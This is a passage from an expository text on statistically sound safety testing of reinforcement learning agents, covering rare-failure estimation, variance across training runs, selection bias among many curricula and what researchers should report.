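Here *x<sub>i</sub>* stands for the conditions in test run *i*, *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is their probability in service, and *q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is their probability in the test. *C<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 otherwise.

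Suppose the delivery robot can crash only on ice, and one trip in 1,000 is icy. About 3,000 crash-free icy trips then show that it crashes on fewer than one icy trip in 1,000, which means fewer than one crash per million trips overall. Testing only on ice cuts the number of test trips by 99.9%, but the result depends on both assumptions. If ice is ten times as common as the operator thinks, the crash rate could be ten times the stated limit. If the robot also crashes on one dry trip in 100,000, tests on ice won't reveal it.

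A tester often doesn't know which conditions are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues trained a program to predict them from the agent's failures earlier in training, when it failed more often. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they used the predictions to choose *q*. The table gives the number of episodes each task took. The first two rows are medians over five agents.

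| Task | Random testing | With predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Find one crash in simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one fall by the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the driving failure rate to within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The testing method also affects which agent a designer would choose. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Guided testing identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one a designer would choose, on average, using random testing.

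The method relies on the finished agent failing in much the same situations as its weaker predecessors. If the predictor misses a kind of failure, the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. It is still correct on average, but only because the few tests that hit the missed failure give it an enormous weight. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the number of tests needed.

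Unequal weights also reduce how much information a test provides. He et al. tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate in 50 weighted trials, which provided only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. They estimated that their method cut the failure rate from 11.2% to 3.7%, but the 95% intervals were 6.2–16.7% and 1.3–6.6%. These intervals also don't account for error in the model that predicted the risks. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a margin of error guaranteed for a finite number of samples, which is more useful for certification than an estimate alone.

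*Subset simulation* breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, as *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains. For example, a tester might find that the robot comes within two metres of a pedestrian on one trip in ten, then restart from those situations and find that it comes within one metre on one run in ten. With six such stages of 1,000 runs each, the tester can estimate a probability of one in a million from only 6,000 runs. Too few runs in any stage can make the final estimate badly wrong. The method also needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. Uesato and colleagues did not use the method because their tests recorded only whether the agent failed.

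All of these methods, like the bounds that Prashant and Easwaran calculate from 1,000 runs, assume that the test conditions represent those in service. More simulated runs reduce the error from chance, but not the error from a simulator that leaves out events that happen in service, such as pedestrians stepping off the kerb.

### The same training can produce different agents

An operator deciding whether to deploy a finished policy only needs to test that policy. Someone comparing objectives, algorithms or curricula also has to repeat the training, because the same procedure can produce different policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several causes, including the network's random starting values, exploration and small inconsistencies in graphics processors. It calls a result from a single training run "an anecdote".

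Suppose nine in ten training runs teach the robot to take the long route and the rest teach it to take the short one. Three runs would all end on the long route 73% of the time, and a researcher who stopped there would think the method reliable. It takes 29 runs, all ending on the long route, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten goes wrong. Testing the first policy on a million trips would not reduce that number, because every trip would use the result of the same training run.

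In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games. Most published results on it came from three or five runs, but the team found that comparing median scores reliably took more like 50 to 100 runs. They also found that one published ranking of two algorithms was probably the wrong way round. Some papers had reported the best score reached during training instead of the final one, and that alone made more difference than the improvements the papers claimed.

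Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for every score. *Bootstrapping* estimates this interval by drawing many new samples from the existing runs, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score varies across them. With only three runs, the intervals tend to be too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It is a stable way to compare typical performance but a poor choice for a safety-critical task, because the dropped runs may include every dangerous policy.

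Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed measures that take bad runs into account. They apply CVaR to the final scores of separate training runs, to repeated tests of one policy, and to drops in performance within a training run. The last shows whether an agent suddenly forgets what it has learned, which matters if it is learning on a real street. They trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated robot tasks. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, at similar levels, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. Both were relatively unreliable after training, which a researcher who looked only at medians would have missed. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still builds on these measures.

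Testing in safe reinforcement learning has improved, though unevenly. For the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the easiest level of each task to see how many runs a comparison needs. On average, the 95% interval extended 90% above and below the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. In two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three gave similar results by chance. Their main results used ten runs, which gave intervals of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

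Given those intervals, new training runs might well reverse some of PPO-PID's narrow failures to meet the cost limit. Tomilin and colleagues averaged each result over 128 test episodes, which is reasonable for a cost that builds up gradually. But a policy with a 1% chance of crashing in each episode would complete all 128 without a crash 28% of the time.

Some recent studies use fewer training runs. Koprulu and colleagues, for example, used five in their harder domains, and He and colleagues did not measure how much their results would vary if they repeated the training.

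### The luckiest of 13,345 curricula

Choosing the best of many candidates creates a further error. In one GridWorld experiment, Foglino and colleagues took the best of 13,345 ten-run averages as the optimum. They do not report running the winners again. The best scores are therefore probably too good, though this is an inference from the design and not one of their findings.

Suppose all 13,345 curricula were equally good, with a true cumulative return of 300 and a standard deviation of 50 between runs. An average of ten runs then has a standard error of about 16. The highest of 13,345 such averages would typically be about 362, which is 3.9 standard errors too high. Ten new runs of the same curriculum would average around 300.

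Real curricula differ in their true returns, which makes the error smaller. If those returns also had a standard deviation of 50, the winner would appear about 205 points above the average curriculum, and about 19 of those points would be due to luck. The error in GridWorld depends on the spread between runs, which the paper doesn't give for each curriculum.

A designer could remedy this by running each of the best 20 curricula 100 more times and choosing among them using only the new results. This would add only 2,000 runs to the 133,450 in the original search. The new winner's score would still be too high, by up to about 9 points in this example, so the designer should test it again before reporting its score.

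Max-return has a similar weakness because it takes the best result from a series of tests. Foglino and colleagues tested each policy once at every pause in learning, which is enough in games where the same actions always have the same results. But if someone tested the delivery robot that way on the short route, the metric would ignore the crashes, and the robot's best score over ten pauses would almost certainly be 100, although its expected return is 78.

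Testing many policies and selecting one that passes can also undermine a safety test. If a designer gives the 299-trip test to 20 policies that each crash on 1% of trips, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Keeping the overall chance of a false pass below 5% would require 597 crash-free trips from each policy. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend correcting for the number of comparisons when researchers test many pairs of algorithms.

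### What to report

A reader can check a claim about safety only if the researchers state what they optimised, what they measured and how many attempts they made. If a test finds no failures, they should report the highest failure rate that the test could not rule out, because no failures in 100 trips is much weaker evidence of a low failure rate than no failures in 3 million. They should also count any harm from training runs used to adjust settings if those runs took place in the real environment. The table gives an invented example for a delivery robot that learns on real streets.

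| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | highest expected return within the crash limit; a crash scores −1,000 |
| Metric | cumulative return over the first 1,000 trips |
| Limit | crash probability of at most 1% on any route the robot chooses |
| Harm during training | 4 crashes per training run on average, 9 in the worst |
| Harm after training | no crashes in 299 trips with the chosen policy, so a rate below 1% with 95% confidence |
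| Number of runs | 20 training runs; 40 curricula compared in simulation, and the winner run afresh |
| Spread | average cumulative return 71,600, with a 95% interval of 70,600 to 72,600; worst training run 66,100 |
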